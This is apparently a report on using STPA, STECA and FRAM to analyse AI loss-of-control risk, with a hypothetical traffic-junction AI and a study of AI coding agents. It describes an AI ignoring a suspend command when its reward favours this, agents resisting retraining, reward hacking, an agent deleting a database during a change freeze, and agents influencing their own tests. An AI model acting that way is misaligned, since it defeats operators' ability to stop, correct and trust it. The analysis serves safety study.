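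Bostrom considers keeping the same final goals even more basic than survival, because an agent with new goals would stop working toward the old ones. An agent that can copy itself might not need any particular copy to survive. If Bostrom is right, the junction AI might have more reason to resist the developers who retrain it than the operator who suspends it for an hour. An analyst should therefore examine the training loop as well as the suspend command.

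Some invented numbers show how the incentive could arise at the junction. Suppose the AI earns one point for each vehicle that gets through. It manages *a* vehicles per minute, the timetable manages *b*, and a suspension lasts *T* minutes. The developers deduct *F* points for ignoring the command and *C* points for an accident, and carrying on has a probability *p* of causing one. If nobody can force the AI to stop, ignoring the command earns more points when

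(a − b)T > F + pC

With a = 20, b = 15 and T = 60, ignoring the command gains 300 points. If F = 100, C = 10,000 and the probability of an accident is 1%, the expected loss is 100 + 100 = 200 points, so ignoring the command gives the higher expected score. At 3%, the expected loss rises to 400 points and obeying is better.

The formula has no term for survival. The AI's incentive to ignore the command comes entirely from being better at moving traffic than the timetable, and it would disappear if the two were equally good. A small change in the reward could make the incentive much stronger. If the developers stop counting vehicles during a suspension, *b* is effectively zero and the gain from ignoring the command is 1,200 points. Obeying would then give the higher expected reward only if the probability of an accident were above 11%. Developers could easily make this change without thinking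 of it as a decision about shutdown.

Instrumental goals blur the division between programmed goals and side goals because they belong to both categories. Staying in charge is a side goal because nobody gave it to the AI, but the AI adopted it to serve a goal that the city did give it. An analyst can record both the immediate aim and the goal it serves, because the latter affects the remedy. Developers can change the reward for traffic flow if the AI stays in charge for the sake of traffic flow, but this may achieve nothing if the AI values staying in charge for its own sake.

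### The main objection

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims within the thesis: that certain things, such as survival or power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and that agents will therefore pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because an agent usually has several goals. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. These other concerns are on the right-hand side of the formula for the junction, and an AI that gives them enough weight will obey.

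His main target is the still stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Some researchers have looked for mathematical support for such fears. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of decision problems, keeping options open is the best policy for most ways of assigning rewards to states. In a simplified case, an agent can end up in any of five states, one of which is being switched off. If we assign five different rewards to these states in every possible order, being switched off gets the highest reward in only a fifth of the orders. In the rest, the agent does better to avoid being switched off.

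Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same kind of counting, most agents should prefer Dreamland to staying active. If that result is right, the shutdown problem can be solved easily by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Anyone who objects that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being off concedes that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Thorstad adds that reshuffling an agent's rewards describes other possible agents, whereas an engineer needs to know about the one that training produced.

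Others are also cautious about the thesis. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives at most even odds that an agent will choose to promote its own survival. The paper argues that its own case for a general incentive against human override does not depend on how goals are distributed among possible agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he suggests that the claim may predict little unless we know the agent's final goals, because we often can't otherwise tell which of its options gives it more power. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which a traffic controller does not have.

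Thorstad's objection is strong against confident predictions of catastrophe but weaker against a hazard analysis. A pedestrian can die because an AI ignored one command for ten seconds, even if the AI has no general tendency to resist and no interest in power. STPA also considers the worst case, so a scenario needs only to be possible. Even odds of resistance would be far too high for an operator who relies on the suspend command. The objection matters more when engineers decide how much to spend on each scenario, because they then need to know what this particular AI learned to pursue, and they can't learn that from a general argument about most possible agents.

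### Wrong goals, side effects and goals mislearned in training

An AI can also do harm without an instrumental goal. Three of the ways are easy to confuse:

| Problem | Example at the junction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Badly specified goal | The developers deduct points for every pedestrian the cameras see waiting. The AI makes people wait so long that they give up and walk away | Change what the reward measures |
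| Side effect | The AI shortens the queues as the city wanted, and drivers start using the road in preference to another, which brings more exhaust fumes to a nearby school | Add the missing concern to the losses and the requirements |
| Goal mislearned in training | The main road was always busy in training, so the AI learned to favour vehicles when it should have kept everyone's wait short. After a football match it leaves a crowd standing at the crossing | Train and test the AI in conditions where the two goals lead to different behaviour |

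Thorstad collects real examples of the first and third problems. Developers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. It learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

Barrett and colleagues describe both problems as errors in people's process models. With a badly specified goal, the developers think they have trained the AI to pursue X, but the reward they wrote measures something slightly different, X′. With a mislearned goal, the reward may be right, but the AI has learned to pursue another goal, Y. In both cases, the tests before release do not reveal the difference because all the goals lead to the same behaviour in the test conditions. The developers need tests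 in which X and the other goals conflict, such as one on a quiet road beside a crowded pavement, rather than more tests of the same kind.

The term "programmed goal" is ambiguous when a goal is badly specified. The AI that drives pedestrians away is pursuing its programmed goal exactly if the term means the reward as written, but is pursuing something nobody wanted if it means what the developers had in mind. Analysts should record the intended goal and the written one separately. Only the mislearned goal is clearly a side goal, because a badly specified goal is one only under the second meaning and a side effect involves no unwanted aim.

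Thorstad expects mislearned goals to become less of a problem as systems train on a wider range of situations. He argues that any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already old by 2026, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused. But an answer in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent will do with real tools, as the Replit agent showed when it deleted a database during a freeze on changes. Thorstad notes that many of the known examples come from very simple systems, but the AI at the junction might well be one too, a small network trained only on traffic.

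### Is loss of human control a loss, a hazard or a cause?

In the right-hand column of the two-by-two table, the operator cannot stop the AI but nobody is hurt. The junction's losses and hazards may not cover this case, so the analyst has to decide whether and where to add loss of human control to the analysis.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found that they differed in too many ways to give policymakers a workable consensus. Definitions from defence, aviation and nuclear power did not solve the problem either. Barrett and colleagues quote two prominent definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining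 control".

STAMP treats every accident as a failure of control. When the van slides over the crossing on ice, control has been lost in STAMP's sense because the system failed to enforce a safety constraint, even though the operator can still direct and suspend the AI. A report will confuse its readers if it uses "loss of control" both for this kind of failure and for an operator's inability to direct or suspend the AI.

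There is a reasonable case for each of the three options:

- **As a loss.** Stakeholders decide what is unacceptable, and the people of the city may find it unacceptable that nobody can overrule a machine, even if it runs the traffic well. Barrett and colleagues cite the view that losing control is a harm in itself.
- **As a hazard.** An AI that nobody can stop may do no damage for years, but under bad enough conditions it will. This matches STPA's definition of a hazard, and designers can do something about it.
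- **As a cause.** When the AI has stale pictures and the operator cannot suspend it, the failed command helps explain why vehicles drive over an occupied crossing.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* mixes the first two options. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. That sounds like a hazard, but the paper also lists "loss of human agency or control" over a company's infrastructure or code as one of its six losses.

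This is not necessarily a mistake, because whether an event is a loss or a hazard depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. A company that can no longer control its own code has suffered a loss. For the society around it, the same event may be a hazard that could later lead to deaths. The two prominent definitions differ in a similar way. One describes people losing an ability that might return, which suggests a hazard, while the other describes a situation with no clear way back, which is closer to a loss.

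For the junction, a hazard is the best choice:

- H-5: The signals operate while nobody can take control of them from the AI in time to prevent harm (L-1, L-2).

Listing H-5 as a hazard lets the analysis cover the right-hand column even when no one is hurt. Listing it only as a cause would limit the analysis to cases where the analyst had already found another hazard, and engineers would have no state to prevent if it were listed only as a loss. The inverse of H-5 is also a useful constraint: someone must always be able to take control of the signals in time. At a crossing this means within seconds, so a suspend command that takes a minute to work does not meet the constraint. If the city values human control in itself, it can add a separate loss and link H-5 to that too.

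H-5 does not mention the AI's aims, because people can lose control of an AI whether or not it has a side goal. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control. The accidental kind includes people becoming too dependent on AI to switch it off, and groups of AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to intervene. The paper recommends measures like circuit breakers for accidents, and a response that escalates in steps for an adversarial AI.

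From the control room, responders may not be able to tell a frozen program from one that is resisting, since in both cases the light stays green after the operator presses "suspend". In either case, the operator should first switch the signals to the timetable in a way that bypasses the AI. The decision to repair or isolate the software can wait until the traffic is safe.

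## What did STPA find in the use of AI coding agents?

Supervising AI companies' coding agents is harder than supervising the AI at the junction, which can only change the lights. The agents write and run the companies' own software, which can include the tools for training and testing AI. Aurelio Carlucci and three colleagues analysed this use of agents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), using STPA and two companion methods. They concluded that people could lose control of the agents through slow decisions, late information and outdated rules, even if no agent had an aim of its own. Simon Mylius had already applied STPA to advanced AI in 2025, focusing on the loss of proprietary information.

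### A company reconstructed from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues analyzed a generic company, which they based on what AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published about their safety policies and models, and on laws in California and the European Union. They assumed that people normally review an agent's code before it joins the shared codebase, that at least some agents run in restricted environments, that the company monitors the agents' work, and that employees can report anything worrying. They then looked for what could still go wrong with these safeguards in place.

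In Step 1, they listed six losses:

- intellectual property or other proprietary information
- the company's adherence to its own ethical standards and safety policies
- reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- compliance with the law
- human control over the company's infrastructure or code.

These are all losses to the company. Carlucci and colleagues treat society as a separate stakeholder at a higher level, because including it would have made the analysis too diffuse. If an agent damaged another organisation's computers, the damage would therefore count only as the company's loss of reputation, money or legal standing. A regulator would have to draw a wider boundary and include losses to the public.

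The table paraphrases the eight hazards. The right-hand column gives an ordinary way each could arise, and some of these examples come from elsewhere in the study.

| Hazard | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| H-1: The AI has more permissions than its task needs | An engineer grants access for one job and forgets to withdraw it |
| H-2: The AI's work goes into use without an effective independent check | A reviewer relies on the agent's own explanation of its code |
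| H-3: Only automated components filter important feedback before it reaches a person | There is too much data for people to read |
| H-4: The safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities or autonomy | The company upgrades the model and leaves the safeguards as they were |
| H-5: The AI receives a problem beyond what the company has validated it for | Success with small jobs encourages an engineer to hand over a larger one |
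| H-6: The AI works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene | Agents become faster, but the approval procedure does not |
| H-7: The AI influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it | Agents write the tests as well as the code |
| H-8: The company depends on the AI in ways that prevent safe shutdown or reversal | Other systems come to rely on the agent's output |

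H-3 is arguably a cause, since it describes one route for feedback, much as "brake failure" describes one component. The others are states that a company could plausibly try to prevent.

The control structure in Step 2 has three controllers:

| Controller | Commands | Controlled process |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Stop an agent; replace its output with a trusted model's | Coding agent |
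| Software engineer | Stop an agent; instruct it by chat; change its permissions | Coding agent |
| Coding agent | Write code; run commands | Company codebase |

Carlucci and colleagues derived 22 unsafe control actions from these seven commands. They also describe the engineers as a controlled process, but none of the commands is addressed to the engineers. The STPA part therefore doesn't examine the deadlines, training or review rules that managers give engineers, although the Moerdijk explosion showed how much instructions from above can matter.

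### A stop command that comes too late

The worked example starts from H-4. Suppose a company replaces its coding model with a more capable one and keeps the old safeguards, including the oversight team's power to stop an agent. The unsafe control action is stopping the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output.

Carlucci and colleagues highlight two causes, neither of which requires anything to break. In the first, the team realises that it should stop the agent, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In the second, the warning exists at its source but reaches the team late. These causes correspond to two of Thomas's four classes of scenario, unsafe controller behavior and unsafe feedback.

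A simple formula, which is not in the study, shows how a change of model can produce this hazard. Let *F* be the time before the warning reaches the team, *D* the time the team takes to decide, *C* the time the command takes to work, and *T* the time before the agent's action does harm. The command comes in time only if

F + D + C < T

Suppose *F* is 10 minutes, *D* is 15 and *C* is 1, for a total of 26. If the old model would take an hour to do harm, the team has 34 minutes to spare. A new model that does the same work three times as fast cuts *T* to 20 minutes, so the stop command comes 6 minutes too late, even though the team, its procedure and the command haven't changed.

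With these invented numbers, the company could solve the problem by letting the person on duty stop an agent without asking anyone, which would cut the total to 11 minutes. It could instead deliver the warning within 2 minutes, which would cut the total to 18. Or it could delay the agent's changes by 10 minutes before they take effect, which would raise *T* to 30. Carlucci and colleagues' constraints include this last kind of remedy: if an agent outpaces its overseers, the company should slow it down or hold back its output until they catch up. For H-4 itself, the company must notice the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to what the existing ones can cover.

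Stopping agents at the slightest suspicion would create other problems. The junction's operator can always fall back on the timetable, but an agent halted halfway through a change may leave the software corrupted. A company that wants its staff to stop agents quickly therefore also needs a reliable way to restore the previous version. In another of the study's scenarios, false alarms erode trust and make people less willing to give or obey the next stop command.

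The study's table links the late command to H-1, H-2 and H-4, but the link to H-4 is looser than it should be. H-4, a mismatch between the model and the safeguards, explains why the command comes too late, whereas an STPA link should identify the hazard that the late command leads to. H-6, which concerns an AI that outpaces its overseers, seems a better match. One could defend the link to H-4 by arguing that a stop procedure that acts too slowly is itself a mismatched safeguard. Still, an engineer who looked up the unsafe control actions listed under H-6 would miss this one.

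### Duties that no named person holds

STPA requires a control structure, and outsiders can only partly reconstruct the one inside an AI company. Carlucci and colleagues therefore also used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which applies STAMP to plans. *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, Fleming's 2015 doctoral thesis at MIT, introduced the method for early-stage projects that don't yet have a detailed design. Analysts usually apply it to a *concept of operations*, a document that describes in ordinary language how a future system will run.

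The analyst identifies each controller, command and feedback channel in the document and builds a control structure from them. The analyst then checks whether someone is responsible for preventing each hazard, whether that duty conflicts with other goals, whether every control loop is complete, and whether controllers that share a process coordinate their commands.

Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, tried this on an American plan to give each aircraft an agreed path through space and time. The plan made air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft both apart and on their paths. Those duties conflict if something else is in an aircraft's path, so Fleming and Leveson added a requirement that separation comes first. They also noticed that an aircraft could receive a new path from both air traffic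 control and its airline. One of their solutions was to exclude the airline from the negotiation once a flight was active. A conventional analysis of the same plan had listed "Human error" as a cause, which gives a designer very little guidance.

AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public documents. The resulting model had 21 control relationships, and the analysis found about 50 points where the documents were incomplete or inconsistent. The documents describe day-to-day controls, such as access restrictions and code review, in fairly good detail, but include much less about who sets the rules and who coordinates the people applying them.

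Four control actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the AI may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, and producing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing or restricting a model, or falling back on a weaker trusted one, if confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

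California's law makes the company legally accountable for reporting, but STECA requires more detail. If an incident happens on a Friday night, an engineer needs to know who decides whether the 24-hour limit applies and how that person will hear about the incident.

The automated controls have a similar problem. The documents describe mechanisms that enforce access rules, limit which commands agents can run, test sensitive code and restrict the agents' environment, but they do not identify who writes and maintains the rules behind those mechanisms. Reviewers look at one change at a time, so many exceptions that each seem reasonable can add up to a policy that nobody would have approved.

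Carlucci and colleagues also report that an executive safety officer can widen deployment by authorising temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but that nobody is named as able to narrow it. However, another row of their table gives the same officer "scaling decisions", which include restricting the scope of deployment. This leaves a narrower but still serious gap, since the public documents do not establish who can pause or restrict a model already in use when people begin to doubt it.

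A gap also means something different here than in air traffic control. If the plan for an unbuilt system has no controller for a task, probably nobody has decided who will do it, but an operating company may have assigned the task years ago without saying so publicly. Carlucci and colleagues found gaps in the public record and say they cannot tell whether the same gaps exist inside companies. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a temporary slowdown, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Someone at OpenAI evidently had the authority to order the slowdown, though pausing training is different from withdrawing a model that employees are using.

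The plan combines several companies' documents, and a role is missing from it only if it appears in none of them. Each company's own documents therefore probably have at least these gaps and perhaps others. The collection will need regular updates. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of how the company handles risks under the European code of practice, came out on 28 May 2026 and is not among the study's sources.

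### How safeguards weaken in ordinary work

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by Erik Hollnagel, instead assumes that work goes right and wrong in much the same way. People constantly make small adjustments because time and information are limited, and these adjustments usually help. According to *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, the variation from one adjustment is rarely large enough to cause an accident, but several variations can reinforce one another and have a disproportionately large effect.

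ICAO's *FRAM* (2024), guidance from the UN's civil aviation agency, explains the method using the example of making coffee. The analyst lists the activities, called functions, such as placing the filter, adding the coffee and pouring the water. Each function can have an input, an output, preconditions, resources, controls and time limits, and one function may need another's output. If someone places the filter carelessly, they may not notice a problem until they add the coffee and water and everything falls down. The analyst looks for combinations like this, including ones in which every function stays within its normal range.

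Carlucci and colleagues modelled the use of coding agents as six functions. Four are activities: directing an agent, producing the code, adding it to the codebase and monitoring the agents. The other two provide the infrastructure and the company's policies. They found four ways in which well-designed safeguards could weaken:

| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Exceptions accumulate and review rules stay the same while the amount of code grows, so several safeguards weaken together |
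| Change of model | An upgrade changes the agent's behavior overnight, but the safeguards were set up for the old model |
| Codebase saturation | Agents learn what is normal from code and tests that earlier agents wrote, so their mistakes can become the standard for judging new work |
| Anchored review | The reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with the code, and tends to confirm it instead of judging the code independently |

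Correlated drift matters because companies rely on several safeguards to catch what any one of them misses. Suppose a company has three independent checks, and each misses one harmful change in ten. All three would miss the same change one time in a thousand. If pressure to work faster tripled each check's miss rate to three in ten, all three would miss 27 in a thousand, which is 27 times as many. These numbers are also invented, and the real result would be worse if the checks tended to overlook the same mistakes.

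The patterns complement the other findings. According to the STECA findings, no published document makes anyone responsible for keeping certain policies current. If nobody does this, correlated drift could result. One hazard identified with STPA is an AI influencing the tests used to judge it. Through codebase saturation, this could happen over months of routine work without anyone deciding to allow it.

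FRAM did not fit the subject perfectly. ICAO's guidance treats technological functions as "relatively stable" and attributes most variation to people and organisations. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop this assumption because a coding agent can give quite different answers to similar requests, at machine speed. They also discarded two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Reporting such failures is good practice, since a method that classed every idea as a danger would not be very useful.

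### Why these hazards need no side goal

None of the eight hazards refers to what an agent is trying to achieve. Late stop commands, forgotten permissions, untested upgrades and hurried reviews do as much damage when an agent has misunderstood its task as when it has adopted a goal that nobody gave it.

This makes it hard to sort the hazards into risks from programmed goals and other risks. If an agent works so fast on its assigned tasks that the engineers can no longer check or reverse its changes, people lose control because the agent is pursuing a programmed goal. The same happens when the junction AI ignores "suspend" to keep the traffic moving. The remedy for the coding agent might be to hire more reviewers or slow the agent down.

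Side goals are still possible causes, and the methods differ in how well they handle them. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that deliberately evades its safeguards would violate this assumption, so FRAM is a poor tool for studying such an agent. STPA has no such restriction because Step 4 can include any cause. About four of the study's 35 general loss scenarios could describe an AI that works against its controllers or misleads them. In one borderline case, the AI has learned to put finishing a task ahead of obeying a stop signal, much like the junction AI whose reward for traffic flow outweighed the operator's command.

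### What only a company's own records could settle

Carlucci and colleagues had only public material and no operational data. The material was enough to build a plausible control structure and identify hazards, although they had expected the analysis to fail without operational data. It could not establish whether any of these hazards occur in practice. The lack of operational data affects FRAM most, because FRAM is meant for work that analysts can observe, and the study had only descriptions of how the work should go. Other analysts might also draw the control structure differently.

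The study does not rank its findings by likelihood or severity. Carlucci and colleagues considered quantitative risk modelling, which divides a danger into steps and estimates the probability of each, but found no accepted way to divide loss of control into steps and no catastrophic cases from which to estimate a rate. It was reasonable not to invent probabilities, but without a ranking the study does not help a manager who can fix only three of the problems decide which to choose.

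The loss scenarios need particular caution because a language model drafted them. It produced about 250, which Carlucci and colleagues say they verified, and a second copy of the model grouped these into the 35 general ones. Thomas's top-down method works the other way, from general scenarios to specific ones. The order matters because grouping removes detail that engineers need. For example, "Feedback missing or delayed" is close to the single-factor entries that Leveson and Thomas warn against, since it does not specify which signal is late or why. Carlucci and colleagues describe the scenarios as candidates and do not claim that the list is complete.

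Companies could test many of the findings against records they already keep or could easily start keeping. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from an alert to an intervention, the number and age of exceptions to the permission rules, and the volume of agents' code compared with reviewers' capacity. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so the researchers propose that companies publish only summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

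## Does STPA find hazards that other methods miss?

Analysts using STPA often find hazards that other methods miss, but they also miss some that analysts using older methods find. The two comparisons with the most detailed counts did not test whether STPA is better at identifying the accidents that later happen.

One method can produce a longer list of hazards than another, a different list, or a list that includes the accident that later happens. Suppose one team analyses the junction with FMEA and lists 40 problems, while another uses STPA and lists 60. Later, someone falls on the crossing, lies still until the cameras classify them as background, and is hurt. If only the FMEA team had listed that problem, its shorter list was more useful. A team can also lengthen its list by splitting one problem into three. To test whether a method catches failures, its results have to be compared with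 real events.

### An experiment with students

The most tightly controlled comparison is *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), in which 21 students at the University of Stuttgart analysed three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of a possible collision. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, each on a different system. For each method, the group had two hours of training and then two hours to produce a shared list of software safety requirements.

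| Average per analysis | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken (minutes) | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA's lead in effectiveness was statistically significant. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally effective, was 0.021 against FMEA and 0.001 against fault trees. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

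The three shares in the first row, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", add up to 100%. That can happen only if no two methods ever led to the same requirement, which is hard to believe for something as simple as a train door, or if the total counts a requirement again each time another method produced it. In the second case, 44% is STPA's share of everything the students wrote down, and it doesn't mean that students using STPA missed the other 56%. They wrote down more requirements with STPA, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those were new.

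The second row comes closer to measuring whether the methods found different things, and there STPA is only slightly ahead of FMEA. The choice of categories may explain part of even this small lead. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements using two schemes, one from NASA and the other Leveson's own list of control-loop flaws, so they partly measured the results in STPA's terms.

Students using STPA took 23% longer than those using FMEA and produced 36% more requirements, which is about 10% more per minute. The STPA students used an average of 116 of the 120 minutes available, so some may have run out of time before finishing.

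Each group handed in one list per system, so the experiment compares only nine lists, three for each method. All of them came from people with little experience of safety analysis. An engineer who has drawn fault trees for twenty years might find many more hazards with that method than a student with two hours' training.

### Two analyses of one braking system

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a possible crash and brakes automatically if the driver doesn't respond. One of the researchers found 22 hazards with STPA, and another, who had long industrial experience, found 21 with FMEA. The team matched the findings hazard by hazard and concluded that the two methods deliver similar results.

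The totals are similar, but the lists are not:

| Which analysis found the hazard | Distinct hazards |
|---|---|
| Both | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |

(A diagram in the paper gives 13 shared hazards and nine found only with STPA. The numbers differ because two of the STPA hazards each match two entries in the FMEA, and the table counts each of these matches once.)

The hazards found only with STPA include the car braking unnecessarily. One would expect STPA to reveal this kind of problem. An analyst who asks how brakes can fail will naturally think of brakes that don't work, but STPA also requires the analyst to ask when a working brake command would be dangerous.

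The STPA analyst missed two of the three problems that the FMEA analyst rated highest. Both were failures in switching between automatic and manual braking. FMEA analysts score each problem by multiplying its severity, its probability and the difficulty of detecting it. Both failures scored 80 out of a possible 125, and only one other problem scored as high.

An analyst can use STPA to find a failed handover between two controllers, a problem similar to one in the Tupolev accident in Moscow. The omission may therefore be due more to the analyst than to the method. The same could be true of the 11 hazards missing from the FMEA. Only one person applied each method, so the comparison can't separate the analyst's effect from the method's.

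Neither analysis produced a hazard the team classed as human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input. But the driver can brake and receives the system's warnings, and could easily come to rely too much on the warnings. STPA's failure to fill this gap is worrying for anyone supervising an AI system.

STPA did better on causes. For the hazards that both analyses found, it gave more detailed explanations, including signals that arrive late.

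### Evidence from nuclear plants and aircraft

Analyses of real plants are less controlled than the experiment but closer to the work of professional engineers. One concern is that STPA might miss hazards that older methods already find, as it did with the switching failures. *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) applied STPA to the backup cooling system for the refuelling pool at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The analysis identified every scenario already in the plant's risk model, which engineers use to calculate the probability of an accident. This is reassuring, but earlier analysts had already thought of those scenarios, and finding them again is easier than predicting an event that nobody had foreseen.

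In a 2014 review for the nuclear industry, the Finnish research centre VTT compared STPA with fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, and reported that in some systems STPA had revealed faults the others missed. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson's team compared STPA with the aviation industry's recommended safety assessment process for an aircraft's wheel brakes, and found that the recommended process had omitted hazards, particularly in software, human factors and operation.

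Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, describes a trial at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which 59 participants attended seminars and workshops on STPA. Thomas reports that they used it to find real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Flaws in real designs matter more than extra items in a student's report. But Thomas is reporting on his own work, as with the applications of his scenario method, and a fair comparison would also have a fresh team re-examine the systems using FMEA or fault trees.

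### Radiotherapy and autonomous ships

*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found too little overlap between studies to compare their results as intended, although radiotherapy should suit such comparisons because many hospitals have analysed similar treatments. The review screened 689 studies and included 62, of which 48 used standard FMEA and six used STPA.

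Even the one study that applied both STPA and FMEA to the same treatment doesn't show which found more problems. It was a 2016 analysis of radiosurgery, which directs narrow beams of radiation at a small target. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, eight of them above the threshold for high risk. STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them. These counts measure different things. Comparing failure modes with unsafe control actions would suggest that STPA found about a third fewer problems than FMEA, while comparing them with scenarios would suggest that it found more than three times as many.

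Another difficulty is that opinions about STPA can spread without being tested, as research on autonomous ships shows. Hoem, Veitch and Vasstein (2022), in *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel*, note that many researchers consider STPA promising for such ships, but they chose another method for their study of a ferry because they thought STPA would take too much time and expertise. In a workshop, they examined a situation where the ferry asks an operator on land for help. They found missing procedures, no emergency plan, and a need for the AI to explain itself. STPA might well have led to the same findings, since all three concern what a controller knows and is supposed to do. But Hoem and colleagues did not run an STPA for comparison, so their study doesn't show which method finds more.

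### Hindsight and blind tests

Well-known accidents such as the Mars Polar Lander's are a poor test of any method because analysts already know what went wrong. A fairer test is to give analysts the design of a system that has had an accident, without telling them about the accident, and see whether they anticipate it.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, ran such a study on a system that injects cooling water into a reactor at high pressure. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides about STPA, lists it as a blind study of several methods to see which could identify the accident. The entry omits the results, so it is more useful as an example of how to design the test than as evidence for any one method.

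A test on a single accident is too small to show how reliably a method finds accidents. A method that finds only one accident in 20 still has a 5% chance of passing. If a method found all ten of ten typical accidents, we could be fairly confident that it finds at least three in four.

The researchers also need to decide beforehand what counts as finding the accident. "The AI gives a wrong command" would cover almost any accident at the junction but would not help an engineer prevent one. A reasonable rule would require the team to have named the command, the context and the cause. The researchers should also report how many scenarios each team listed, because a team that lists ten thousand will probably include the right one, but the engineers may never get to it.

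### How much does the lack of probabilities matter?

STPA does not estimate how likely a hazard is. An engineer can use a fault tree to calculate that one accident is a hundred times as likely as another, and spend money accordingly. STPA alone produces a list of things that could happen, with no obvious way to decide which to address first.

Defenders of STPA can reply that for new software-heavy systems the probabilities are often guesses. Hoem and colleagues, who don't use STPA, argue that there is too little experience with autonomous ships to supply the data, and that any estimate would be very uncertain. A trained model that its developers replace every few months poses the same problem, because the old version's record may not apply to the new one.

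Scores can also be misleading, and Sulaman and colleagues cite an example from the FMEA of the braking system. An attack in which someone poses as one of the car's sensors has the maximum severity of 5, but the analyst gave it a probability of 1 and a detection score of 3. Its total is therefore 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, the lowest of all 21 problems. A warning display that fails to light up scores higher, at 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. Hindmarsh and colleagues warn against comparing such scores between hospitals, because each hospital assigns them differently.

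This reply is a good reason to distrust precise-looking numbers, but people with limited budgets still have to choose which hazards to address first. Ranking by severity alone is of limited help. Sulaman's STPA put 16 of its 22 hazards in the top class, "catastrophic", so an engineer would still have to choose among those 16.

Combining the methods makes more sense. Engineers can use STPA to find the scenarios, then calculate probabilities for parts with known failure rates, such as pumps and valves. In the American nuclear industry, researchers have put unsafe control actions from STPA into fault trees for this purpose. For parts without known failure rates, such as a trained model, a team can rank scenarios by how bad the outcome is and how many safeguards could prevent it, and state that the ranking is a judgment.

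### Can anyone show that the list is complete?

No analyst can prove that a list of hazards is complete, whichever method they use, even if they check for all four of STPA's types of unsafe control action. This matters most when engineers want to leave out a safeguard because the analysis did not reveal a need for it.

The staff of the American nuclear regulator raised this issue in a section they wrote for Thomas's report. Nuclear engineers often protect plants against unknown flaws through *design diversity*, in which two systems do the same job in different ways so that one flaw is unlikely to defeat both. The staff worried that an operator might omit this protection and claim that STPA, or a similar method, had identified every significant hazard. They wanted such an operator to show that the plant is as safe as the present rules would make it, with an extra margin because the regulator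 has little experience with such claims.

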